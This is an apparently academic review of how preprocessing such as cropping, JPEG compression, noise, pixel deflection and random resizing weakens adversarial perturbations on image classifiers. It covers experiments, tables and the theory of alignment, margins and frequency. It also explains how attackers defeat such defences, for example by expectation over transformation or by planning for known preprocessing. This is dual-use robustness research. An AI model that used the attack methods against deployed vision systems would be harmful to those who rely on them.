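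After this crop, the same sign perturbation had to be 5.0 to 6.3 times as large to fool the networks again. The listed results for all the crops range from 3.0 to 6.3 times, although the paper's text gives 5 to 8 times for the sign attack. If the network were linear and the margin stayed the same, a factor of 3.0 to 6.3 would mean that ρ was between about 0.16 and 0.34. This rough estimate suggests that a crop removes most of the alignment.

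Luo and colleagues found that the linear model holds approximately, but only near the original photograph. If the network were fully linear, the effect of adding a perturbation to a photograph would equal the network's response to the perturbation alone, but they found no relation between the two. They also found that the part of the perturbation lying on the object lowered accuracy nearly as much as the whole perturbation, while the part on the background left accuracy about 40 percentage points higher. In effect, the weights in the linear model depend on what the network has recognised.

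Pixel deflection, a defence that replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, is also hard to explain by alignment alone. Prakash and colleagues report that it recovers a significant share of the correct labels, even though they replaced only about 0.1% of the pixels. In the linear model, replacing so few entries would leave ρ at about 0.999. Their full defence also smooths the image, which must lower ρ further. The replacements alone could restore a label only if the image were barely misclassified or the new pixel values disturbed the network in some other way.

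### Images that are only just misclassified

Some versions of IGSM stop at the first wrong label, which leaves the margin just below zero. In the linear model, almost any loss of alignment then restores the correct label. On ImageNet, the wrong label is often similar to the right one. Prakash and colleagues found that in 38% of cases it was the category the network had ranked second for the clean image, and they give the Indian and African elephants as an example of such a pair.

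If the margin matters, preprocessing should work less well against perturbations that go well past the boundary. Luo and colleagues tested their sign attack both at the smallest size that fools the network on each image and at a fixed size of 5.3 grey levels. The table compares top-5 accuracy in the two cases.

| Network | No attack | Smallest perturbation | Same, then cropped | Fixed size of 5.3 | Same, then cropped |
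|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4% | 0.0% | 72.1% | 8.6% | 52.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4% | 0.1% | 72.9% | 17.9% | 61.3% |
| VGG | 85.4% | 0.1% | 68.6% | 12.4% | 48.7% |

Cropping's recovery rate was 12 to 20 percentage points lower for fixed-size perturbations than for minimal ones, although the fixed-size attack had fooled the networks on fewer images before cropping. This fits the margin explanation well. Recovery rates measured on minimal perturbations are therefore a poor guide to recovery from attacks that use their whole budget.

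Adversarial images can be fragile even when they are not close to the decision boundary. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) ran PGD for a fixed number of steps, with a budget of 8/255, against a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. On the straight line from the original image to the adversarial one, the label changed after 43% of the distance on average, so the attack had gone well past the boundary. The adversarial images were further from the nearest boundary than the originals, at a mean L2 distance of 0.37 against 0.27. Adding noise still tended to move the network's output back towards the true category.

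### Fitting one network and one pixel grid

Roth and colleagues conjecture that common attacks find perturbations that "overfit to specifics of x", where x is the image. This is plausible for iterative attacks because they fit the perturbation to the shape of one network's loss around one image, as in the two-pixel example. That shape differs for another network, or for the same network given a shifted image.

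Perturbations lose strength when they are transferred between networks. Luo and colleagues limited them to a size that people would at most slightly notice. Accuracy fell to between 10% and 20% when the attack used the target network, but was still 40% to 60% in the worst case when the perturbations came from another network. Neither of their attacks was IGSM, and their sign attack used only one gradient, so some of this dependence on the network exists even without iteration. More iterations may increase it, which is one possible explanation for the falling transfer rates that Tao and colleagues measured.

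Shifting an image can weaken a perturbation even when the network stays the same. Luo and colleagues cropped each photograph to its object and computed a new sign perturbation for that crop, which left top-5 accuracy below 1%. They then shifted the crop so that about 12% of it was background, without changing the scale. Accuracy rose to 70.7% for AlexNet, 73.3% for GoogLeNet and 64.0% for VGG. A perturbation made for a crop is therefore sensitive to shifts, as one made for the full image is, but it is aligned to the crop's pixel grid instead of the full image's.

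Random noise can also weaken the perturbation's effect. Roth and colleagues mapped the average probability of the true category in planes spanned by the perturbation and a random direction. The adversarial image lay in a narrow cone surrounded by the true category, so moving sideways from the image, as random noise does, raised the probability of that category. They used this result to build a test that adds noise to an image many times and checks whether the scores consistently drift towards another category. On five ImageNet networks, the test flagged 99.6% to 99.9% of images attacked by PGD with ε = 2/255, and 0.3% to 1.9% of clean images.

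This drift does not always restore the correct label. In Roth and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, noise made the true category more probable, but on average never the most probable. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, used a different CIFAR-10 network and a different loss, and found a range of noise levels at which the true category was the most probable. Whether plain noise can restore the label therefore seems to depend on the network and the attack. Roth and colleagues infer the true category from the direction of the drift instead of relying on noise to restore the label.

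The evidence that extra iterations overfit the perturbation to the image is mixed. Roth and colleagues found nearly constant rates of detection and correction from 10 to 1,000 PGD iterations, whereas overfitting should make long attacks easier to expose with noise than short ones. This is only weak evidence against overfitting, because their detection rate on this network was about 95%, which left little room for an increase. Kurakin and colleagues found evidence for overfitting. Iterative images on which the classifier was confidently wrong survived photography less often than others, the opposite of what the margin explanation predicts.

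### Is the perturbation just high-frequency noise?

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, like a sky that gets lighter towards the horizon, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. JPEG compression and blurring remove mostly high frequencies. If the perturbation consisted of high frequencies and the object of low ones, this would explain why these methods weaken the perturbation.

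*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) gives a theoretical argument for this view. It argues that low-frequency changes tend to distort the image more than high-frequency changes with the same spectral energy, so an attacker who wants little distortion should use high frequencies. This cannot be true if distortion is measured by L2 distance, because by Parseval's theorem changes with equal spectral energy produce equal L2 distance at any frequency. High frequencies can only have this advantage under a different measure of distortion. The argument also omits how strongly the classifier responds to each frequency, which matters at least as much to an attacker.

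In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured the average spectrum of the PGD perturbations that fooled a network. For an ordinarily trained network, the energy was spread about evenly over all frequencies. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the perturbations had a larger share at high frequencies than photographs do. For a network trained on adversarial images, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency and resembled natural images.

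Filtering can weaken the perturbation even if its energy is spread evenly across frequencies. A filter that keeps the lower half of the frequencies in each direction keeps a quarter of all the waves. In the linear model with unrelated signs, it therefore keeps about a quarter of the perturbation's effect, the same ρ as averaging 2 by 2 blocks. A photograph loses much less because little of its energy is in the removed waves.

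The pattern also varies between datasets. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) attributes the high-frequency view to experiments centred on CIFAR-10, and argues that defences based on it may not work well on larger datasets such as ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found damaging components at both ends of the spectrum on CIFAR-10, but mainly at low frequencies on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

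*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used wavelets to split FGSM and PGD images for four convolutional networks into bands of coarser and finer detail. On ImageNet and both CIFAR datasets, the adversarial images differed most from the originals in the finer parts of the coarse band. No wavelet completely separated the perturbation from the picture. The method compares the clean and adversarial images within each band, so the results depend on how much of the picture is in that band as well as on the perturbation. The results are therefore not directly comparable with the spectra of Yin and colleagues.

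The findings most likely disagree because a gradient attack changes an image in whatever ways the network is sensitive to. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, took the Fourier transform of the gradient and found that networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, training method and architecture. Spectra measured on convolutional networks may therefore not hold for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

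ImageNet classifiers can use both low and high spatial frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered photographs. Accuracy stayed above 30% when only blobs of colour remained, and reached about 50% when only fine detail that people could hardly see remained. They also added waves of a single frequency to the validation images of a normally trained ResNet-50. The network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker could still exploit many of the frequencies left after removing the high ones.

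Prakash and colleagues likewise observed that adversarial perturbations are not mostly high-frequency, and they suggest that amplitude matters too. Their defence shrinks small wavelet coefficients, since the important features of a photograph generally produce large ones. JPEG uses fixed tables to round coefficients of every size, which damages some of the picture along with the noise. In their tests, wavelet denoising defended against well-known attacks better than the block-based transform used in JPEG.

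Luo and colleagues restored most of the labels with shifted crops, which fits a loss of alignment much better than an effect of frequency. Frequency cannot explain the result because a shift moves every wave in the image without weakening it, apart from what enters and leaves at the edges.

### Why the photograph survives

Preprocessing would achieve little if it weakened the evidence for the object as much as the perturbation. Luo and colleagues write the score after a crop as the sum of two terms, one for the clean photograph and one for the perturbation:

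$$w\cdot T(x) + w\cdot T(\delta)$$

They argue that the first term, the clean photograph's score, changes little because networks learn from objects at many positions and scales. Perturbations look nothing like those objects, so this tolerance doesn't extend to them. In their separate measurements of the two terms, the crop reduced the perturbation's effect by more than it changed the clean photograph's score.

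Cropping to the object also removes distracting background, which could account for some of the recovery. On clean photographs, cropping raised top-5 accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points. To rule out background removal as the main cause, Luo and colleagues used perturbations computed for cropped images, which had hardly any background left to remove, and found a similar recovery. These crops followed outlines drawn by people, which is a practical problem, but crops chosen automatically from the most eye-catching parts of the image gave similar results. They brought accuracy under the smallest sign perturbations to between 66.6% and 73.0%.

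Classifiers tolerate only a limited amount of change to a clean image. In an example from Prakash and colleagues, a clean ImageNet photograph kept its label after pixel deflection changed 1% of its pixels. In *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier*, Kou, Lee and colleagues (2019) applied far more deflection to handwritten digits, both clean and altered by FGSM. For the digit 8, deflection restored the label of 24% of the adversarial images, but only 78% of the clean images kept theirs. Misclassified clean images often received the same wrong labels as the adversarial ones. After 800 deflections in a 784-pixel image, the network's outputs no longer distinguished the digits properly.

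A stronger change therefore reduces both terms, and the label is right only while the clean margin exceeds what remains of the perturbation's effect. The following invented figures continue the linear example with ε = 2:

| Preprocessing | Margin of the clean image | ρ | Effect of the perturbation | Margin of the attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.0 | 5.4 | −2.4 |
| Mild | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
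| Moderate | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Strong | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

Only the moderate change restores the label. The strong change removes more of the perturbation, but it also makes the classifier mislabel the clean image.

The classifier's tolerance of image changes explains why it still recognizes the photograph after preprocessing, but not why a perturbation must stop working. A perturbation that shares some properties of real objects, such as patterns that still work after a shift, might keep fooling the classifier for the same reason.

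### Perturbations made for the changed image

Every recovery described so far involved a perturbation that the attacker had computed without allowing for the change that followed. An attacker who knows T can rearrange the inner product:

$$\nabla f(Tx)\cdot T\delta = \bigl(T^{\top}\nabla f(Tx)\bigr)\cdot\delta$$

The bracket on the right is the gradient passed back through the preprocessing. In the linear approximation, the most damaging perturbation moves each pixel value in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry. Preprocessing could block this attack completely only by making every entry zero, and the output would then not respond to any small change in the image. If the preprocessing is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

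In the linear model with ε = 4 and a margin of 3, the original sign perturbation lowers the margin by 10.7. Averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels reduces this effect to a quarter, 2.7, so the correct label returns. If the attacker instead gives all four pixels in each block the same sign, chosen for the block as a whole, the effect after averaging is about 4.0 with the same ε, and the label stays wrong.

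The results of Fawzi and colleagues suggest that preprocessing is unlikely to remove all such perturbations just by restricting the directions an attacker can use. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions would need a perturbation only about ten times as long, which could still be too faint to see. As a demonstration, they built a perturbation entirely out of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and the network labelled the resulting photograph "pineapple". Real preprocessing doesn't leave a random set of directions, so the factor of ten is only a guide.

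Attacks can still work when restricted to low frequencies. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested leading ImageNet defences from a 2017 competition and found that models trained on adversarial images were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended models. However, people could see these perturbations at the competition's limit of 16/255.

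Attackers can also avoid making images that are unusually sensitive to noise. Hosseini and colleagues made adversarial CIFAR-10 images with scores similar to those of ordinary images, both with and without noise. The adversarial images were nearly as stable under noise as clean ones, and the detection rate of Roth and colleagues' test fell to 2.2% or less.

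## Tests with photographs, compression, blur and noise

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, which removes the attacker's control over individual pixels. They did not adapt the perturbations to the camera, so the test simulated an attacker unaware that the images would be photographed. They also measured the effects of simpler changes, including JPEG compression, which other groups then studied in more detail.

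### The photograph experiment

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with FGSM, IGSM and the least-likely-class version of IGSM, at four budgets from 2 to 16. They printed pairs of clean and attacked images at 600 dots per inch on a Ricoh office printer, with a QR code in each corner of the sheet. They then photographed the sheets with a handheld Nexus 5X phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. They deliberately let the angle, distance and lighting vary somewhat, because this could destroy perturbations that depend on exact pixel values.

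Software located the QR codes, straightened the page and cropped each picture to its original size. If it missed any of the four codes, the researchers discarded the whole photo, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images.

Each attack and budget was tested on two sets of 102 images. The first set was drawn at random. The second contained only images that the network labelled correctly when clean and mislabelled after the attack, with a probability of at least 0.8 for its top answer and the true label outside the top five. This second set represents an attacker who tries many images on a computer and prints only the most promising. The table gives the top-1 destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that photography undid.

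| Attack | Images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| FGSM | preselected | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| IGSM | random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| IGSM | preselected | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Least-likely class | preselected | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

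Larger perturbations mostly survived better, but the attacks that were strongest on the computer survived worst. Destruction rates alone could exaggerate this, because each attack fools a different set of images. FGSM may fool mainly the pictures that the network finds hard, while the least-likely-class attack fools nearly all of them, including easy ones whose labels return readily. Accuracy over all the random images avoids that problem, and at ε = 16 it gives the same order:

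| Attack | Clean, digital | Clean, photographed | Attacked, digital | Attacked, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.3% | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| IGSM | 81.4% | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Least-likely class | 79.4% | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

Photographing the images did not change accuracy under FGSM, because it corrected a few labels and made about as many others wrong. Under the least-likely-class attack, accuracy rose from 1% to 60%, not far below the 71.1% for photos of the clean images. FGSM, the simplest attack, was therefore the most effective against photographed images.

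According to Kurakin and colleagues, a camera destroys the perturbations of iterative attacks more easily because they are subtler. IGSM also fits the perturbation to one exact arrangement of pixels, which a photo does not reproduce.

### Why high confidence did not help

With FGSM, the preselected images, which the network mislabelled with great confidence, survived photography better than random ones at all four budgets. With both iterative attacks, they survived worse than random ones at every budget, which Kurakin and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", meaning fine adjustments of pixel values to one another, and that photography breaks these. If so, confidence measured on the original file is a poor guide to how the network will label nearby versions of the image.

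The preselection may also have changed which pictures were tested. After photography, the network recognised 93.3% of the clean pictures preselected for IGSM at ε = 16, but only 81.8% of those preselected for FGSM. The iterative attacks can confidently fool the network even on pictures that it recognises easily, and photography should also restore the correct labels of such pictures more easily. The experiment can't separate this explanation from co-adaptation, because the two kinds of image set contained different pictures.

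### Small samples, one network and one camera

The random-set destruction rates are calculated from fewer than 102 images, because only successful attacks count. The published percentages imply about 50 such images each for FGSM and IGSM at ε = 16, and about 70 for the least-likely-class attack. At these sample sizes, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 6% to 25% for FGSM, 28% to 54% for IGSM and 61% to 81% for the least-likely-class attack. The order of the three attacks is therefore fairly reliable, but small differences, such as the one between 52.1% and 52.4% for IGSM, are not meaningful.

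The experiment shows that some perturbations survive one printer and one phone, but it can't give a general survival rate for cameras, or for networks other than Inception-v3. A larger sample would not have shown how much the results depend on the equipment. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), which tested printed patches against object detectors, attributes most of the loss of effectiveness between computer and camera to the imaging process, including camera processing, pixelation and compression, which differ between phones. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), also on patches and detectors, 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital patch and its print, and pixel values varied over short intervals even in controlled conditions.

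In a recent camera test of different attacks, the one that succeeded more often digitally again succeeded less often in photographs. *STROKE* (2026) covers a small part of the image, nominally 2%, instead of changing every pixel slightly. It succeeded on 99% of images digitally and 46% after photography from 20 centimetres with no tilt. An earlier attack, IMPACT, succeeded on 85% digitally and 52% in photographs. The protocols for the two attacks were similar but not identical, and the test does not replicate the IGSM experiment.

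### Testing one image change at a time

A photo combines many changes, so Kurakin and colleagues also tested simpler ones separately: brightness, contrast, Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression. They used the same 1,000 randomly chosen validation images for each of these tests, so the results are statistically firmer than those from the photographs. All the detailed results are for ε = 16.

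Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and IGSM images and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class images. The alignment explanation predicts this, because these changes neither move nor mix the perturbation's entries. Adding 20 to every pixel value leaves the perturbation unchanged, apart from clipping at 255, and changing the contrast scales the perturbation and the picture together.

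Blur, noise and JPEG compression had much larger effects, with destruction rates as high as 80% to 90% for the iterative attacks. FGSM images were again the most robust, and least-likely-class images were the least robust. None of the changes destroyed every adversarial image.

### How JPEG discards information

JPEG was an obvious candidate for a defence because nearly every device can already apply it. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, describe four steps:

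1. Convert red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Store the colour channels at lower resolution, since people notice loss of colour detail less.
3. Split each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength.
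4. Quantise the coefficients, meaning round them to a limited set of values.

*Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models* (2025), which uses JPEG to test image watermarks, gives the rounding step as

$$C_q(u,v) = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{C(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right)$$

where C is a coefficient, Q is the matching entry in a fixed table, and u and v identify the wave pattern. The decoder multiplies the result by Q again. Entries for fine patterns are generally larger, so JPEG rounds fine detail more coarsely. A lower quality setting increases the entries. The cosine transform itself loses nothing, and neither does the final packing of the numbers into a file. The losses come from the rounding and from the reduced colour resolution.

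Suppose a fine pattern has a coefficient of 3, an attack raises it to 8, and Q is 20. Both values round to 0, so JPEG erases the attacker's change. Rounding can also enlarge a change. If Q is 10 and the attack raises a coefficient from 143 to 146, the original value rounds to 140 and the attacked value rounds to 150, so a difference of 3 becomes a difference of 10.

This rounding helps to explain why JPEG works best on small perturbations. In a grey image, changing every pixel in a block by ε changes the block's 64 coefficients by a root-mean-square of ε, because the transform preserves the sum of squares. If the quantization step Q is 20 and the picture's own coefficients are near zero, changes smaller than 10 are rounded away. For a noise-like perturbation, that removes nearly all of the changes when ε = 2, but when ε = 16 about half are larger than 10 and survive in some form.

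### Early JPEG tests

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, tested FGSM on the ImageNet validation set with an older network, OverFeat. At ε = 1, the attack lowered accuracy from 58% to 23%, and JPEG compression at quality 75 raised it to 48%. At ε = 5, compression raised accuracy only from 11% to 26%, and at ε = 10 from 9% to 17%.

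Dziugaite and colleagues also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well as JPEG. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them randomly across the pixels and added them back. Accuracy at ε = 1 fell to 7%, below the 23% without compression. The benefit therefore depended on how JPEG's changes fit the picture, not only on their size. They suggested that natural images lie in a limited "JPG subspace", and that compression pushes an attacked image back towards it. They concluded that JPEG was far from a solution, since even their largest perturbations were barely visible.

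Das and colleagues varied the JPEG quality from 100 down to 20 on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. They attacked the images with FGSM and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Stronger compression helped at first, but past a certain point errors increased again, probably because of JPEG's own distortions. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, most of the benefit appeared at quality 100, where rounding is minimal. Das and colleagues suspect this benefit came from the reduced colour resolution, which applied at every quality setting.

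They also retrained the network on compressed images to produce nine versions, then classified each picture by a vote of these versions across nine compressed copies of it. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 79.6%, with no loss on clean images. The attack targeted only the original network.

Neither group tested IGSM. Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) tested it in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, using 1,000 ImageNet images and Inception-v3. They set the compression level by how much it changed the attacked image, measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). The first column of the table converts PSNR to the root-mean-square change in grey levels, and the other columns give accuracy.

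| Change made by JPEG | FGSM, ε = 5 | FGSM, ε = 10 | FGSM, ε = 20 | IGSM, ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 24.4% | 26.6% | 1.6% |
| 7 levels | 36.9% | 26.0% | 28.3% | 3.1% |
| 10 levels | 50.2% | 31.9% | 28.3% | 22.9% |
| 14 levels | 49.9% | 45.7% | 31.7% | 45.2% |
| 18 levels | 37.9% | 41.5% | 36.1% | 39.3% |

Larger perturbations needed stronger compression. JPEG compression had almost no effect against IGSM until the compression changed the image by more than 7 levels, and it worked best at 14, close to the attack's budget of 15. Without compression, IGSM was much stronger than FGSM, but with compression at 14 levels, accuracy was about the same on images attacked with IGSM at ε = 15 as on those attacked with FGSM at ε = 10. Aydemir and colleagues do not report accuracy on compressed clean images, so the table doesn't show how much of the remaining error came from the compression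 itself.

### JPEG on current architectures

The closest recent replication is by Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*. They ran IGSM for ten iterations against a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, then compressed the images. Most of their tests used Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished categories. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under attack at ε = 8/255.

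| JPEG quality | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, attacked | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 99.8% | 4.0% | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 95 | 99.8% | 15.3% | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| 75 | 99.7% | 82.4% | 99.9% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 96.3% | 99.9% | 15.9% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 56.1% |
| 10 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 99.2% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 93.1% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 91.1% |

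The old result holds on both networks, but they need very different amounts of compression. Quality 75 restored most labels for the ResNet and almost none for the transformer. Räber and colleagues conclude that this transformer is less robust, but do not identify the cause. Perturbations computed on it may rely more on the coarse patterns that JPEG keeps, though the researchers did not measure this. The recoveries also depend on the attacker not knowing about the compression. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the attack took JPEG into account, accuracy on ImageNet was below 1% for both types of network at the same budget.

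Imagenette makes compression look almost free, because a blurry picture is still easy to place in one of ten distinct categories. The full ImageNet validation set gives a more realistic cost. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, compressed clean ImageNet images at quality 25, without retraining the networks:

| Network | Uncompressed | Quality 25 | Loss in points |
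|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.3% | 54.7% | 12.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 66.3% | 13.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.0% | 70.7% | 9.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.8% | 68.7% | 10.2 |

At the same quality setting, a ResNet-50 lost 0.2 points of accuracy on Imagenette and 13.8 on ImageNet. The transformers lost less. But on Imagenette, ViT-B/16 regained most of its labels at ε = 8/255 only at a quality of about 10, and compression that strong would reduce accuracy more on ImageNet.

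Evans and colleagues also argue that compression makes networks easier to attack if the attacker perturbs the image after compression instead of before. They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. Its accuracy was 23.4% under FGSM, 45.9% when the attacked images were then compressed, and 8.5% when the images were compressed before the attack. However, these accuracies seem to come from different perturbation budgets. The breakdown by budget lists the 8.5% at ε = 0.06 (on the 0 to 1 scale), where FGSM without compression left only 10.0%. At the same budget, compressing first made the attack only slightly stronger in this test.

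## Tests of purpose-built preprocessing against an unaware attacker

JPEG compression and blur long predate adversarial images, but in 2017 and early 2018 three research groups designed preprocessing specifically to undo adversarial perturbations on ImageNet photographs. Xie and colleagues resized and padded each image at random. Guo and colleagues cropped and compressed images, and rebuilt them from a sample of their pixels or from patches of other photographs. Prakash and colleagues swapped a few pixels and then smoothed the result.

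In the main tests of purpose-built preprocessing, the attacker did not know about the preprocessing. Such tests measure how easily preprocessing disrupts finished perturbations, not how hard it is to fool the network and the preprocessing together. Athalye and Carlini had defined the unaware attacker in earlier work only to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak opponent. They note that many older defences had already passed such tests. Their attack on pixel deflection, the method of Prakash and colleagues, accounted for the preprocessing and reduced accuracy to 0%.

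### Random resizing and padding

The defence of Xie and colleagues resizes each 299 by 299 image at random and places it at random in a 331 by 331 frame of zeros. If the resized image has sides of s pixels, it fits into the frame in (332 − s)² positions, which is 1,089 for the smallest size (s = 299) and 4 for the largest (s = 330). Adding these up gives the number of possible outcomes:

$$\sum_{s=299}^{330}(332-s)^2 = 33^2 + 32^2 + \dots + 2^2 = 12{,}528$$

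Xie and colleagues put these steps in front of four existing networks without retraining them. On 5,000 clean images that all four networks labelled correctly, the defence lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

They attacked the networks with FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), an iterative attack that minimises the L2 size of the perturbation together with a term that rewards a wrong label. The table gives accuracy for Inception-v3. In the last two columns, the attacker knew about the defence and computed the perturbation for one of its possible outcomes or for 21.

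| Attack | No defence | Defence, unaware attacker | Defence, attacker plans for 1 outcome | Defence, attacker plans for 21 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 31.1% | 54.5% | 53.9% | 34.0% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| C&W | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

Against the unaware attacker, the defence restored nearly all labels under the two iterative attacks, DeepFool and C&W, but far fewer under FGSM. Xie and colleagues attribute this difference to overfitting by the iterative attacks. However, those attacks also look for the smallest perturbation that works, so they tend to produce images that are only just misclassified.

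Another of their tests suggests that this matters a lot for DeepFool. They changed only the brightness of the images, by a random amount of up to 32 grey levels, which leaves the perturbation almost intact. On Inception-v3, this raised accuracy under DeepFool from 0% to 79.4%, but accuracy under FGSM at ε = 10 only from 33.0% to 33.2%. Most of the DeepFool images therefore needed only a slight disturbance to regain their correct labels, so the 98.3% in the table is weak evidence that random resizing is especially good at removing perturbations.

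Xie and colleagues did not include IGSM in their main tests. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) ran the public code for this defence against IGSM with a budget of 16 in *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, using 5,000 correctly classified images for each network. The defence raised accuracy from 11.4% to 90.6% on Inception-v3, from 3.4% to 88.2% on ResNet-50 and from 21.6% to 87.5% on Inception-ResNet-v2.

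These IGSM images may have been unusually easy to restore. JPEG compression alone brought accuracy on Inception-v3 to 77.5%, whereas Aydemir and colleagues had reached at most 45.2% with JPEG on the same network at a budget of 15. Different images or attack settings could explain the gap, but Mustafa and colleagues do not report the step size or the number of iterations for their ImageNet attacks.

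### How small a change is enough

Xie and colleagues tested padding and resizing separately in two smaller tests on 500 images, which they had first enlarged to 330 by 330 pixels. In the padding test, they placed each image in a 331-by-331 frame, where it has only four possible positions. The attacker computed a perturbation for three of them, and the researchers tested it on the fourth, so the image moved by just one pixel. In the resizing test, they enlarged the image from 330 to 331 pixels. The table again gives accuracy for Inception-v3.

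| Attack | Positions the attacker planned for | Image moved by one pixel | Attacked form, resizing test | Image enlarged by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 34.5% | 38.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.9% | 97.2% | 2.6% | 99.4% |
| C&W | 0.8% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 97.8% |

Enlarging the image by one pixel did much more to counter the attack than moving it by one pixel. This may be because moving the image keeps the perturbation's pattern intact, and a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position. Enlarging the image blends neighbouring pixels and shifts different parts of it by different fractions of a pixel. Part of the difference may come from the attack, since a perturbation that works in three positions is more likely to work in a fourth.

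The larger test, with 21 outcomes, supports this last point. The attacker used five image sizes, with up to five positions for each, and looked for one perturbation that worked for all of them. Accuracy under C&W fell from 96.9% to 62.9%, and under FGSM at ε = 10 the defence no longer helped at all, even though the attacker had covered fewer than 0.2% of the possible outcomes. Since planning for a single outcome had gained the attacker nothing, the trend suggests that planning for more than 21 could weaken the defence further. Xie and colleagues nevertheless present the remaining accuracy as evidence of robustness even to a very strong attack.

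The most accurate combination added random resizing to a network trained on adversarial images from several models, a method called ensemble adversarial training. A slightly modified version came second among 107 entries in a 2017 defence contest. Under FGSM at ε = 10, the original combination scored 94.3%, but the trained network scored 90.2% even without preprocessing. Under C&W, preprocessing raised accuracy from 0.9% to 98.8%. That fell to 86.1% when the attacker planned for 21 possible outcomes of the preprocessing.

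### Cropping, rounding and rebuilding the image

Guo and colleagues compared five kinds of preprocessing on a ResNet-50, which takes images of 224 by 224 pixels:

- Cropping: cut out 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels, enlarge each to full size and average the network's predictions. Each square covers about 16% of the image.
- Bit-depth reduction: round every colour value to one of eight levels.
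- JPEG compression at quality 75.
- Total variation minimisation: discard about half of the pixels at random and compute a smooth image that fits the rest.
- Quilting: rebuild the image from small patches of clean photographs.

Total variation minimisation finds the image z that solves

$$\min_z\; \lVert M \odot (z - x)\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

Here x is the image as received, M is 1 for the pixels that the method keeps and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and between neighbouring columns. The first term keeps z close to the retained pixels, while the second penalises fine variation. Guo and colleagues set λ to 0.03. In a patch of plain sky where the perturbation makes the values alternate between 146 and 154, setting every pixel to 150 removes the variation and changes each retained pixel by only 4 levels.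 Smoothing away the edge of a building would require much larger changes, so strong edges mostly survive.

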